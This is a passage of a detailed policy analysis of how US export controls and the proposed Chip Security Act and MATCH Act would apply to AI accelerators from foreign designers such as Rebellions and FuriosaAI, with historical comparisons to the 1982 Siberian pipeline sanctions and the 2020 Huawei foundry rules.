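Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect. A foreign company reading the official code in early 2026 would have found a worldwide licence requirement that officials had been told not to enforce.

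BIS sent the replacement, a final rule, to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the worldwide licence requirement. It returned to the country groups in the 2023 rule, with narrower additions for risky destinations and data centres, rather than creating a new global system. But Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide destination scope of section 734.9(h).

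BIS therefore now has jurisdiction over many sales for which it requires no licence. This matters because Congress could attach a hardware governance requirement to every advanced chip subject to the EAR. Such a law would now cover most sales of Korean accelerators to Japan, which it would not have done in 2023.

### The four sales

The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to the Korean accelerator, assuming a TPP of 16,000.

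| Sale | Subject to the EAR? | Licence needed? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a cloud provider in Korea | Yes | No | The buyer has a Chinese parent, or will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |
| To a data centre in Japan | Yes | No | The same |
| To an AI company in the Emirates | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer is on the approved list | The buyer joins or leaves the list |
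| To an internet company in China | Yes | Yes, and BIS will presumably refuse | The designer sells the chip in the United States and ships from there |

If TSMC ships the accelerators from Taiwan to Korea, the EAR treat the shipment as a reexport, even though the chips have never been in the United States. If the designer takes delivery and then sells them to the cloud provider within Korea, the EAR also cover that sale, as an in-country transfer.

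BIS would require a licence for this sale if the cloud provider were the Korean subsidiary of a Chinese company. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May that the licence requirement applies in any country to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The requirement dates from 2023, but confusion over the Diffusion Rule had raised doubts about it.

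The control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which could cover the sale to Japan, applies above 12 million TPP, or 750 of these accelerators. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit just by spreading the machines over several buildings. Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, does not count towards the limit.

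The Korean designer needs a licence only if it knows about this use when it sells. If the Japanese operator takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. BIS gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The exemption for approved Emirati buyers removes the need for a licence but does not change BIS's jurisdiction. If BIS took a buyer off the approved list, that buyer's accelerators on order would need a licence again.

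The sale to China faces the most obstacles. The accelerator could meet the performance limits for case-by-case review, which are a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, this review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny reexports. To qualify, the Korean company would have to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States before sending them to China. Its lack of American customers would still rule out the sale, because shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026).

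US law might not apply to a different chip. Axelera's Metis falls outside 3A090 as long as the company sells it for edge uses, so section 734.9(h) does not cover it. A faster accelerator would fall outside that section only if its designer used none of the listed technology or software and the factory making it had no essential equipment derived from American technology. No designer in South Korea, Japan, the UK, the EU, Canada, Israel or India has access to such a factory for advanced chips.

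### Approved and authorized designers

These tests depend on knowing what the chip is, and the foundry often does not know. A customer may understate a design's performance, and its contract may bar the foundry from examining the design files. The customer may also order several modest dies and have another company package them into one powerful chip.

The January 2025 due diligence rule deals with this by making the foundry assume the worst. It presumes that an advanced logic chip, roughly one made with 16-nanometre technology or newer, belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

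- The designer is "approved" or "authorized", so the foundry may rely on what the designer says about the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list confirms the transistor count.

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025 after reviewing their compliance history, ownership and trade. Other companies can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. A committee from several US agencies then considers, among other things, whether the applicant can prevent misuse and diversion of computing power and whether officials need to visit. A refusal doesn't create a new licence requirement, so applying carries little legal risk.

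Authorized designers get the same trust provisionally because of where they are based. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in US Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which contain members of international export control arrangements and other close partners. They cannot be located in an arms-embargoed country or have an ultimate parent there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS.

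| Place | Main country group | Can a designer based there be authorized? | Companies on the original approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A:5 | Yes | None |
| Japan | A:5 | Yes | Mitsubishi, Sony |
| UK | A:5 | Yes | Only BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British company |
| EU | A:5, except Cyprus and Malta | Yes, except in Cyprus and Malta | Infineon, Nokia, NXP |
| Canada | A:5 | Yes | None |
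| Israel | A:6 | No | None, though Habana's parent, Intel, is approved |
| India | A:5 | Yes | None |

India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, while Israel is in A:6, which has fewer privileges. Location could therefore qualify an Indian start-up for authorization but not NextSilicon, which is based in Givatayim, Israel. NextSilicon can still apply for approval, and TSMC can still try to overcome the presumption by counting transistors.

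Until 13 April 2026, a designer in a qualifying country became authorized once it agreed to supply the information. Since then, it must also have applied for approved status, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on 14 April and received no decision would have lost its authorization on 11 October. Rebellions, FuriosaAI, Preferred Networks, Graphcore, VSORA and Taalas were not on the original approved list, so a long delay at BIS could leave any of them neither approved nor authorized. BIS can add names, so the current list may differ from the original.

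Losing the status would do the most harm to companies whose chips are large but not especially good at AI. A big server processor from Fujitsu or SiPearl could exceed the 30-billion-transistor limit while scoring too low for 3A090, and its foundry might then have to treat it as an AI chip. The loss would do little harm to Hailo or Axelera, because Hailo's chips and Axelera's Metis should have far fewer transistors than the limit. It would not change how BIS classifies Rebel-Quad, which belongs in 3A090.a with or without the status.

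Status also affects where a designer can have its products assembled. BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which lets companies send advanced chips to private businesses for development, production or storage without a licence, as long as the final customers are not in an arms-embargoed country. Under the January 2025 terms, 3A090.a chips qualify only if an approved or authorized company designed them. The exception became more important in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where many companies package chips or build servers. Nvidia is approved and could use the exception to send chips to a factory in Malaysia, but FuriosaAI might need a licence to send RNGDs to the same factory if it were neither approved nor authorized.

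The November rule cut the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips. BIS says it wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that order from foundries elsewhere. South Korea, Japan, the UK, Canada, India and the EU countries with designers in the inventory are not on the licence list. Israel is in one of the listed groups, but it is also in A:6, whose members the 2023 rule exempted. If BIS has restored that exemption, the cut should not apply to Israeli designers either.

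Korean companies could still lose business. The rule sharply cuts back a fast track that relied on approved packaging companies to clear orders from designers in third countries, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in Korea's Electronic Times. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies, but the article describes concern that the rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. Samsung and five other Korean companies were on the original list of 24 approved packagers.

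The due diligence rule's reporting requirement may be its most useful part for a regulator planning hardware rules. Every quarter, a foundry that makes 3A090.a chips for an authorized designer must tell BIS which products it made and how many it sold. BIS may therefore already have sales figures for small foreign designers that Epoch AI does not track. The reports stop once a designer becomes approved, so BIS would then lose this source.

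### From controlling a sale to controlling a chip's design

These rules let BIS stop a shipment of Korean accelerators to the Emirates, but none of them requires a designer to build anything into a chip, such as secure keys or location firmware.

Where a sale needs a licence, though, BIS could probably get much the same result by making a chip security mechanism a condition of the licence. BIS often attaches conditions to licences. For China, the January 2026 policy already requires independent testing of the chips, and the Federal Register text also requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A licence for the Emirates could require each accelerator to answer a location check once a month. A designer that wanted the sale would then change the design without BIS having to order it.

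This would not work for the sales to Korea and Japan, which need no licence. BIS could cover those sales by requiring a licence for every country and exempting chips that carry a mechanism. The Diffusion Rule had this structure, with a worldwide licence requirement and exceptions for companies that met certain conditions. But BIS would be reviving a requirement that it dropped in November, partly because allies had objected to it.

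A narrower option would be to single out one company. Section 734.9 allows BIS to notify a person individually that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and which licence requirements apply to them. Senior officials could use such a notice to require the Korean designer to get a licence for sales that wouldn't otherwise need one, and then attach conditions to the licence. That would be much quicker than a new regulation, but it would look like an attack on one Korean company if Nvidia and AMD faced no similar demand.

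It is unclear whether such conditions would be lawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government broad power to require licences, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions. Export rules also influence chip design already. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 to fit just under the thresholds. But a condition on a risky shipment is easier to defend as export control than a standard for every chip sold between friendly countries, because such a standard looks more like product regulation. The Chip Security Act may reflect doubts about whether BIS has this power, or a belief that BIS won't use it unless Congress insists.

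BIS could apply gentler pressure through the approved list. The committee that reviews applications already considers whether a company can guard against diversion, and it could count location verification in the applicant's favour. This would matter more to a designer that wanted to assemble servers in Malaysia without a licence than to one that made everything in Taiwan and sold only to Korea and Japan.

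A licence condition also binds the licence holder, which may not be the designer. If TSMC or a distributor ships the accelerators to the Emirates, it could confirm that the location firmware was installed at the time of shipment. But if the firmware later needed a security update, the Korean designer might be the only company with the keys to sign it.

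## Writing the hardware requirement so that it covers foreign designers

The Chip Security Act would settle much of the doubt about BIS's power to require chip security mechanisms, because Congress would order the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, to require them. Whether that order covers the Korean designer depends on a few definitions, some of which have changed between versions of the bill.

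### Versions and status

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was among the original cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In late June, Huizenga (2026) proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add a revised text to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House does not seem to have voted on it. The only Huizenga amendment in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, concerns missile technology for Britain and Australia.

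The Senate offered a better route. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reports that in July Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on China in their defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that Congress expected to release the final defence bill within days.

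Until that happens, the June text is the latest full version, but negotiators may have changed any clause in it since then. A lawyer advising the Korean designer should compare it with the final defence bill before relying on any of its definitions.

The main duty has become looser over time. The amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 would have required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, required a mechanism that could reliably show illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". In June, Huizenga replaced that phrase with a narrower one that limits the duty to what Commerce's own recommendations to Congress support.

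Nobody can therefore know what the Korean designer would have to build until Commerce makes its recommendations. Under the June text, Commerce must make them within 210 days of the bill becoming law, propose a rule within 270 days of that date and finish the rule within a year of it. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year.

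The designer's best chance to influence the rule would come during those months. Commerce must consult companies in the chip supply chain, whether or not they are American. It must also consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it need not consult the Korean or Japanese governments. Once the rule is final, the designer could do little in court, because the June text exempts it from ordinary judicial review, as other export control decisions already are.

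### Which chips and which shipments

The June text defines a covered product by its export category, mainly 3A090 and the matching categories for computers, and does not mention the designer's nationality. Rebel-Quad and RNGD qualify on the same terms as an Nvidia H100.

The definition also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". That phrase would help Commerce cover a chip that its designer had scaled down to fall just under the thresholds, as FuriosaAI could do by halving RNGD's speed. But the company would not know whether the scaled-down chip was exempt until Commerce decided.

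The Act excludes ordinary central processors and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These exclusions resolve two of the doubtful cases among the foreign designers. Axelera's Europa and Tenstorrent's Blackhole fall under 3A090 however their makers advertise them, but the Act would not cover them as long as they stayed out of the data-centre market. It would not cover Fujitsu's and SiPearl's server processors either.

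The duty applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered chip "to or within a foreign country". Some shipments fit that description better than others, even assuming that every chip meets the 3A090 thresholds:

| Shipment | Does the June text apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC sends RNGDs from Taiwan to a FuriosaAI customer in Korea | Yes | The chips move between two foreign countries |
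| The Korean designer ships from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan | Yes, if the EAR apply to the chip | The same |
| Rebellions sells chips that Samsung made in Korea to a Korean telecoms company | Unclear | The chips cross no border and have had no earlier user |
| NextSilicon ships chips from Taiwan to a US national laboratory | No | The destination is the United States |
| The laboratory later sends those chips to Israel | Yes | The chips leave the United States |

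Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States. A foreign designer with only American customers could therefore sell an untracked version, although those customers might have trouble reselling it abroad.

Rules may also vary by region and by company. Commerce could ask for location verification in Malaysia and accept an annual inspection in Japan. It could let FuriosaAI rely on inspections while requiring Nvidia to use location software. That would help a small company, but Nvidia could fairly complain that its rival had lighter duties. The clause would also let Commerce do the opposite and apply the stricter rule to foreign designers.

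### The Korean chip that US law does not reach

The June text takes its definitions of "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" from section 1742 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section defines all three terms only for items subject to controls under the Act. It defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of such an item within the same foreign country.

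So the definitions do leave a gap. If a Korean accelerator is outside US jurisdiction, shipping it to Japan is not a "reexport" under the statute, and the Act would impose no duty on anyone. The words about functionally equivalent items don't close this gap, because they add chips to the requirement without adding kinds of shipment. The purpose of the mechanism also suggests that the Act does not cover such a chip. The mechanism must show whether someone has *illegally* diverted the chip, and selling a chip to China breaks no US export rule if those rules do not apply to it.

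Almost no advanced chips fall into this gap at present. The foreign direct product rule puts nearly all of them under the EAR, wherever they are going, because they are made with American tools. But that worldwide scope is set by regulation, and BIS could narrow it without asking Congress. If BIS restored the 2023 wording, the designer's sale to Japan would normally fall outside the Chip Security Act. An administration that gave up worldwide jurisdiction to settle a trade dispute with Seoul would also end the tracking of Korean chips, perhaps without intending to.

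A lawyer for the Korean designer could argue more boldly that the chip is not "subject to controls" at all because its sale to Japan needs no licence, but this would probably fail. The chip remains on the control list, and the duty in the June text does not depend on a licence. The argument would have been stronger against the August 2025 version, whose duty to notify the government fell on people who had received a licence or other authorization.

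The Korean telecoms sale in the table raises a different problem. If Samsung makes and packages the chips in Korea, they reach their first customer without leaving the country. Rebellions could argue that a first sale does not change the end user, because the chips had none before. BIS would presumably answer that a chip gains a new end user when it passes from its designer to a data centre. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one line to the requirement.

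Public descriptions of the bill leave out these questions. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Most foreign-designed accelerators never enter the United States. The June text still covers many of them, but through borrowed definitions that a supporter could easily overlook.

### Who would have to comply

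Huizenga applied the main duty to the product. Commerce must require covered chips "to be secured", but the text does not say who must secure them. The proposed rule must invite comments on which categories of people the duty should bind. *UNANIMOUS*, his office's press release on the committee vote, describes a duty on "advanced chip manufacturers", but the June text does not direct Commerce to apply the duty to a company that only fabricates chips. TSMC would have no duty to secure FuriosaAI's chips, and Samsung would have none to secure Rebellions' chips, though it would have to secure an accelerator of its own design.

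This leaves the designer, the seller, the distributor and the data centre as candidates for the duty. Exempting the Korean designer would not always spare it the work. If the duty fell on a Japanese distributor, the purchase contract would probably still require the designer to supply the firmware and keys.

Commerce could keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale or distribution, including foundries, to provide information for it. The Korean designer might have to tell a US agency which Korean companies had bought its chips. The proposed rule must set out how the requirements would work in countries with privacy or data localisation laws that restrict sending some information abroad, but Commerce would decide how much flexibility to offer.

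### A waiver that depends on foreign chips

Huizenga's text also deals with what happens if the rule leaves too many foreign chips uncovered. Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign accelerators are with American ones. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, it may waive any of the Act's requirements if it finds all of the following:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
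- Requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests.
- "Any and all" powers under the 2018 Act have failed to deal adequately with problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the requirement.

Commerce must notify Congress at least 30 days in advance, with detailed figures to justify the decision.

American companies' obligations would therefore depend partly on chip designers in places like Seoul and Bristol. Commerce could not easily justify a waiver if few untracked foreign chips were on the market. But if a foreign designer such as Rebellions grew large while remaining uncovered, Nvidia could cite it in asking Commerce to waive the tracking requirement for everyone, and American chips might then go untracked as well.

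The last finding makes a waiver hard to obtain. Read literally, it would require Commerce to use every relevant export control power before granting one, including powers to extend jurisdiction over foreign products. An American company that wanted relief would first have to press for tougher controls on its foreign competitors. Diplomacy does not count toward the finding, so Commerce could make it without ever having asked Korea to adopt a matching requirement. Even if Korea agreed to require every Rebel-Quad to report its location, the chips could still be foreign products "not covered by the requirements of this section", because the requirement would come from Korean law.

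Allied designers currently sell too few chips to justify a waiver. Huawei sells far more, and the clause does not distinguish Chinese chips from Korean ones. If Commerce ever used the waiver, Huawei's exports would be a more plausible reason than Rebellions' exports, and no agreement among allies could remove that reason.

### Limits on what the chip must do

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch that can disable a chip remotely, geofencing that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. This helps foreign designers at first. FuriosaAI could comply without paying for a new version of RNGD's silicon, and its customers in Korea would have less reason to fear that Washington could turn off their machines.

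A chip that lacks secure keys is more constrained by its hardware. It may be unable to send a location server a signed reply that an impostor could not copy, and new firmware might not fix this. Nvidia can build on its existing security features, but a start-up that left those features out to save time would have to rely on inspections or attestations until its next design.

Commerce must choose techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, but the text does not specify for whom they must be feasible. A method that works on Nvidia's chips may be impossible on a start-up's, so the Korean designer's lawyer should ask Commerce to judge feasibility separately for each product. Commerce could do this under its power to vary the rules by company.

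These limits are also weaker than a prohibition, because they state only that nothing in the Act *directs* Commerce to demand such features, and another clause preserves its other export control powers. In a second stage, Commerce must assess within two years, and then annually for three years, whether chips need enhanced mechanisms, and it may require them up to two years after an assessment. Because that power is optional, the limit on what the Act directs might not prevent Commerce from demanding new hardware. Fractile, Olix and Openchip, which have not finished their first chips, would be unwise to assume that firmware will always be enough.

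The June text also requires Commerce's first report to include any recommendations for letting chips with security mechanisms go to more countries under easier export rules. If such a recommendation took effect, FuriosaAI might be able to send tracked RNGDs to Malaysia without a licence. That would be a strong commercial reason to adopt the mechanism, but the text does not relax any control itself.

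### Inspections and attestations

A small designer might prefer inspections to software or new silicon. A few thousand accelerators may sit in only a handful of data centres, and visiting those could cost less than building and maintaining a location system. The inspection option in the June text covers "periodic" audits at the user's approved destination. This wording fits licensed sales best, since a sale from Korea to Japan that needs no licence has no approved destination.

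Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or made at short notice. An operator that knew the date could move chips back into place before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could prevent this by requiring surprise visits in its rule, since the definition does not forbid them.

The attestation option is harder for foreign companies to use. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewrite proposed that July, would have let only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries certify that all their chips were accounted for. The June 2026 text adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a Korean cloud provider.

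But Huizenga left the next condition almost unchanged. Commerce must still find that "the United States-headquartered entity or its subsidiaries" keeps continuous, secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Read strictly, this means a reliable Korean provider could sign the attestation but never meet the condition, because no American company runs its data centre. The condition could also be read to apply only when the signatory is American, but then a Korean provider would face no express control test, which Congress seems unlikely to have intended.

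The option works well for a foreign designer whose customers are American. If a US cloud company bought Korean accelerators for a data centre in Japan, it could attest for them as well as its Nvidia chips, and the designer might have to do almost nothing. The same accelerators in a Korean company's data centre nearby could need a location system or an inspection. The designer would therefore have a reason to favour American customers, and Korean and Japanese cloud providers would have a reason to object to the bill.

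### The dispute over feasibility and competition

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, strongly opposes the bill. It argues that Congress would be rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could damage global trust in American chips, according to the June 2026 article *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Industry supporters responded with their own letter, signed by GeoComply among others. GeoComply verifies internet users' locations and would have an interest in a larger market for location checks.

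Foster's account undercuts the claim about feasibility. He says Nvidia told him privately that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November. This is a sponsor's account of a private conversation and deserves some caution, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

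That is strong evidence that Nvidia can deploy location software on chips in customers' hands. But the software covers only about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, and most of those customers presumably had no wish to defeat it, whereas a smuggler would. Nvidia's success also does not show that a company like FuriosaAI could run a similar service at a tolerable cost per chip, since FuriosaAI would have to spread the cost over thousands of chips instead of millions.

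Supporters say the bill is needed because of the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs it, cites Financial Times reporting that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on that scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling machines with its chips into China. All of this evidence concerns American chips, so it justifies starting with them but is much less useful for judging how urgently the rule needs to reach Rebellions.

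FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Buyers who want the fastest chips would then accept tracking, because Huawei could not offer a comparable product.

The argument is weaker against allied designers. Rebel-Quad's TPP is a little under half that of Nvidia's B200, so a buyer who wanted to avoid tracking would lose some performance but could still build a useful cluster, if Rebellions had enough chips to sell. Wider coverage would also ease the association's worry about trust. If every advanced chip reported its location, buyers might still dislike the system, but switching to a Korean designer would not let them avoid it.

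### Drafting changes that would close the gap

Congress could write worldwide jurisdiction into the Act itself. The Act would define a covered foreign shipment by the chip's performance and the American technology used to produce it, instead of borrowing a definition that depends on BIS's regulations. BIS could then no longer exempt Korean chips, either accidentally or deliberately. US negotiators would therefore lose a concession to offer Seoul or Tokyo, and allied governments that protested against the Diffusion Rule in 2025 would face a similar claim of US jurisdiction in permanent law.

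A requirement covering the first sale inside the country of manufacture would apply to Rebellions' sales to Korean telecoms companies. This would be hard to defend politically, because the United States would be regulating a sale between two Korean companies of a chip designed and made in Korea. Those buyers are also unlikely to smuggle the chips. A narrower version would exempt the first sale and require a mechanism before any resale or shipment abroad. The risk is that the second owner would have to obtain the mechanism from a designer with no duty to help.

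Naming the designer as the responsible party would deal with that risk, because the designer would have a clear duty to supply firmware, keys and updates for the life of the chip. But it would be answerable for chips it no longer owned, and a small company might need insurance or a contractor to run the system. Penalties would be hard to collect from a designer with no assets in the United States. Congress could drop the exemption for fabricators and forbid TSMC and Samsung to deliver chips without a mechanism, but a foundry cannot tell whether the owner later turns the firmware off.

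The attestation clause needs a smaller change. Congress could let any operator approved by Commerce attest for its chips, wherever it is headquartered, and apply the same test of secure control to every operator. BIS would have to vet more companies, and would find it harder to punish a false statement by a company that operated entirely in Japan. In return, Korean designers could sell to Korean and American cloud providers on equal terms.

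An equivalence clause would let Commerce accept another country's hardware requirement in place of its own, and count chips that meet that requirement as covered when it considers a waiver. Korea could then regulate Rebellions without the company also having to answer to BIS for the same mechanism. Commerce would have to judge whether Korea's standard was strict enough and whether Korean officials enforced it. It would also need the power to withdraw its acceptance, or buyers could turn to whichever approved country checked least.

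## Extending US jurisdiction when allies have not agreed

An equivalence clause is useless if Korea has no requirement of its own for Commerce to accept. The US could then try to bind Korean designers without the Korean government's consent, as it has tried before with companies in allied countries. In 1982, it gave up after five months because European governments told their companies to ignore the US rules. In 2020, when it targeted the Chinese company Huawei, it succeeded almost immediately.

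### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s Western European companies were building turbines and compressors for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to West Germany, France and Italy. Their governments wanted the gas and the factory orders. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration barred American companies from sending oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences, even for contracts they had already signed.

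The licences mattered because the turbines used rotors designed by General Electric. GE could no longer ship them, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique made the same rotors under licence. A ban on American exports alone might only have moved the order to France.

European governments refused to cooperate. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid several companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. West Germany and Italy supported their companies in honouring their contracts. When the equipment left port, the Commerce Department barred the companies that had shipped it from receiving American oil and gas technology.

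Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver, citing the US ban. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver or pay a penalty.

The court reasoned that a country may not normally regulate conduct abroad, and that no exception applied. Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, regardless of who owned it. The sale did not threaten US security in the way international law requires for an exception, and it had no direct harmful effect inside the United States. The Korean designer has no American parent, so it could argue more easily than Sensor that it is not a US company.

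The Dutch court could enforce the contract, but it could not protect Sensor in the United States or stop the US government from punishing its parent in Texas. The ruling also came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and binds nobody outside the Netherlands, so it is only an example of how an allied court might reason.

Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to a tougher common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied joining any such agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

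### Huawei and the foundries

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because they had too little American content to fall under US rules. BIS closed that gap in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries used American equipment to make from Huawei's designs.

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had provided roughly a seventh of its revenue. It said it would also stop shipments to Huawei in mid-September, when a 120-day grace period for chips already in production ended. In August BIS widened the rule to cover almost any chip sold to Huawei, and Samsung and SK Hynix halted supplies too. The governments in Taipei and Seoul did not order the companies to keep supplying Huawei.

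BIS enforced the rule in 2023, when it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for continuing to supply Huawei after its two competitors, one of them Japanese, had stopped. But TSMC later made large numbers of AI dies that reached Huawei through another customer, which helps explain why BIS now makes foundries check who designed a chip.

### Why the two cases ended differently

| | Siberian pipeline, 1982 | Huawei, 2020 | Hardware requirement for Korean accelerators |
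|---|---|---|---|
| What the US could withhold | Parts and future licences, though Europe could already make the rotors | Tools, software and servicing that a foundry needs constantly | Design software, and the foundry's tools and servicing |
| What the home government wanted | The pipeline, and the jobs that came with it | To stay on good terms with Washington | Probably both US goodwill and a national chip industry |
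| Who was the target | A project that Europeans had chosen | One Chinese company | Every buyer, including Korean ones |
| Notice | None for existing contracts | 120 days for chips in production | About a year while Commerce writes the rule |

Dependence on American technology explains much of the difference. A turbine maker that already had its rotors and drawings could finish the job without American help, but a foundry's machines keep needing spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. TSMC would therefore have risked its whole business by continuing to supply one customer.

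The target also affected how much resistance the United States met. Foundries could drop Huawei and sell the same capacity to other customers, and few governments wanted to defend a Chinese telecoms company against the United States. In 1982, European governments were defending their own energy policy. They also resented that Washington told European engineers to give up their Soviet market a year after it had resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union.

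A US hardware requirement for Korean accelerators would have leverage like that behind the 2020 controls, but its target would be closer to that of the 1982 controls. It would cover Korean chips in Korean data centres, which Seoul would have good reason to consider a domestic matter.

Rebellions would be the hardest case. Washington could press TSMC to stop making chips for FuriosaAI until the company complied, and the Korean government could do little about a factory in Taiwan. But Samsung makes Rebellions' chips in Korea, where the government could order it to deliver them, as France ordered Dresser. Washington would then have to decide whether to threaten Samsung, one of the world's three makers of high-bandwidth memory, because Rebellions' chips lacked location firmware, and such a threat would be hard to believe.

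### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn this kind of pressure into a procedure with deadlines. The bill covers chipmaking machines, not accelerators. Senator Ricketts's office says its purpose is to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

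Supporters want to close a gap between American and allied rules. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but less than the United States does. FDD Action (2026) argues that Chinese chipmakers have used the gap to import hundreds of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, a generation older than ASML's best, and used these older machines to make advanced chips. Congress also lost patience with the executive branch. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that BIS had updated its chip controls every year from 2022 but made no substantial change after December 2024. BIS has since issued its November 2026 rule.

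The fullest public account of how the bill would work is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in committee in April. It sets out these steps, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- BIS and the State Department start talks with allies immediately, and within 90 days list the equipment and Chinese factories that need controls.
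- By day 120 they tell Congress which allies have not adopted matching controls and what further incentives might persuade them.
- By day 240 they either certify that every allied supplier has matching controls or name the ones that do not. Commerce can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
- If they cannot certify every ally, Commerce must extend US controls to the equipment that the named countries export. BIS also writes to the heads of the companies affected, setting out their duties and the penalties.

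An ally's controls need only have "the same practical effect" as the American rule. Once an ally aligns, BIS and the State Department may lift the US controls on its exports, but they don't have to, so an ally that aligned late would depend on American goodwill to get its jurisdiction back. If an ally later weakens its controls, even just by granting licences more freely, the two agencies must restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that it has done so.

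The Commerce Department could extend its control in two ways. It could claim jurisdiction over any Dutch machine that contains any controlled American content at all. Or it could restrict the use of essential American components, so that ASML could no longer get them for machines going to China. The second method requires a smaller legal claim over Dutch goods and could be just as effective, since it relies on Washington's undisputed authority over American parts.

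### A deadline that keeps changing

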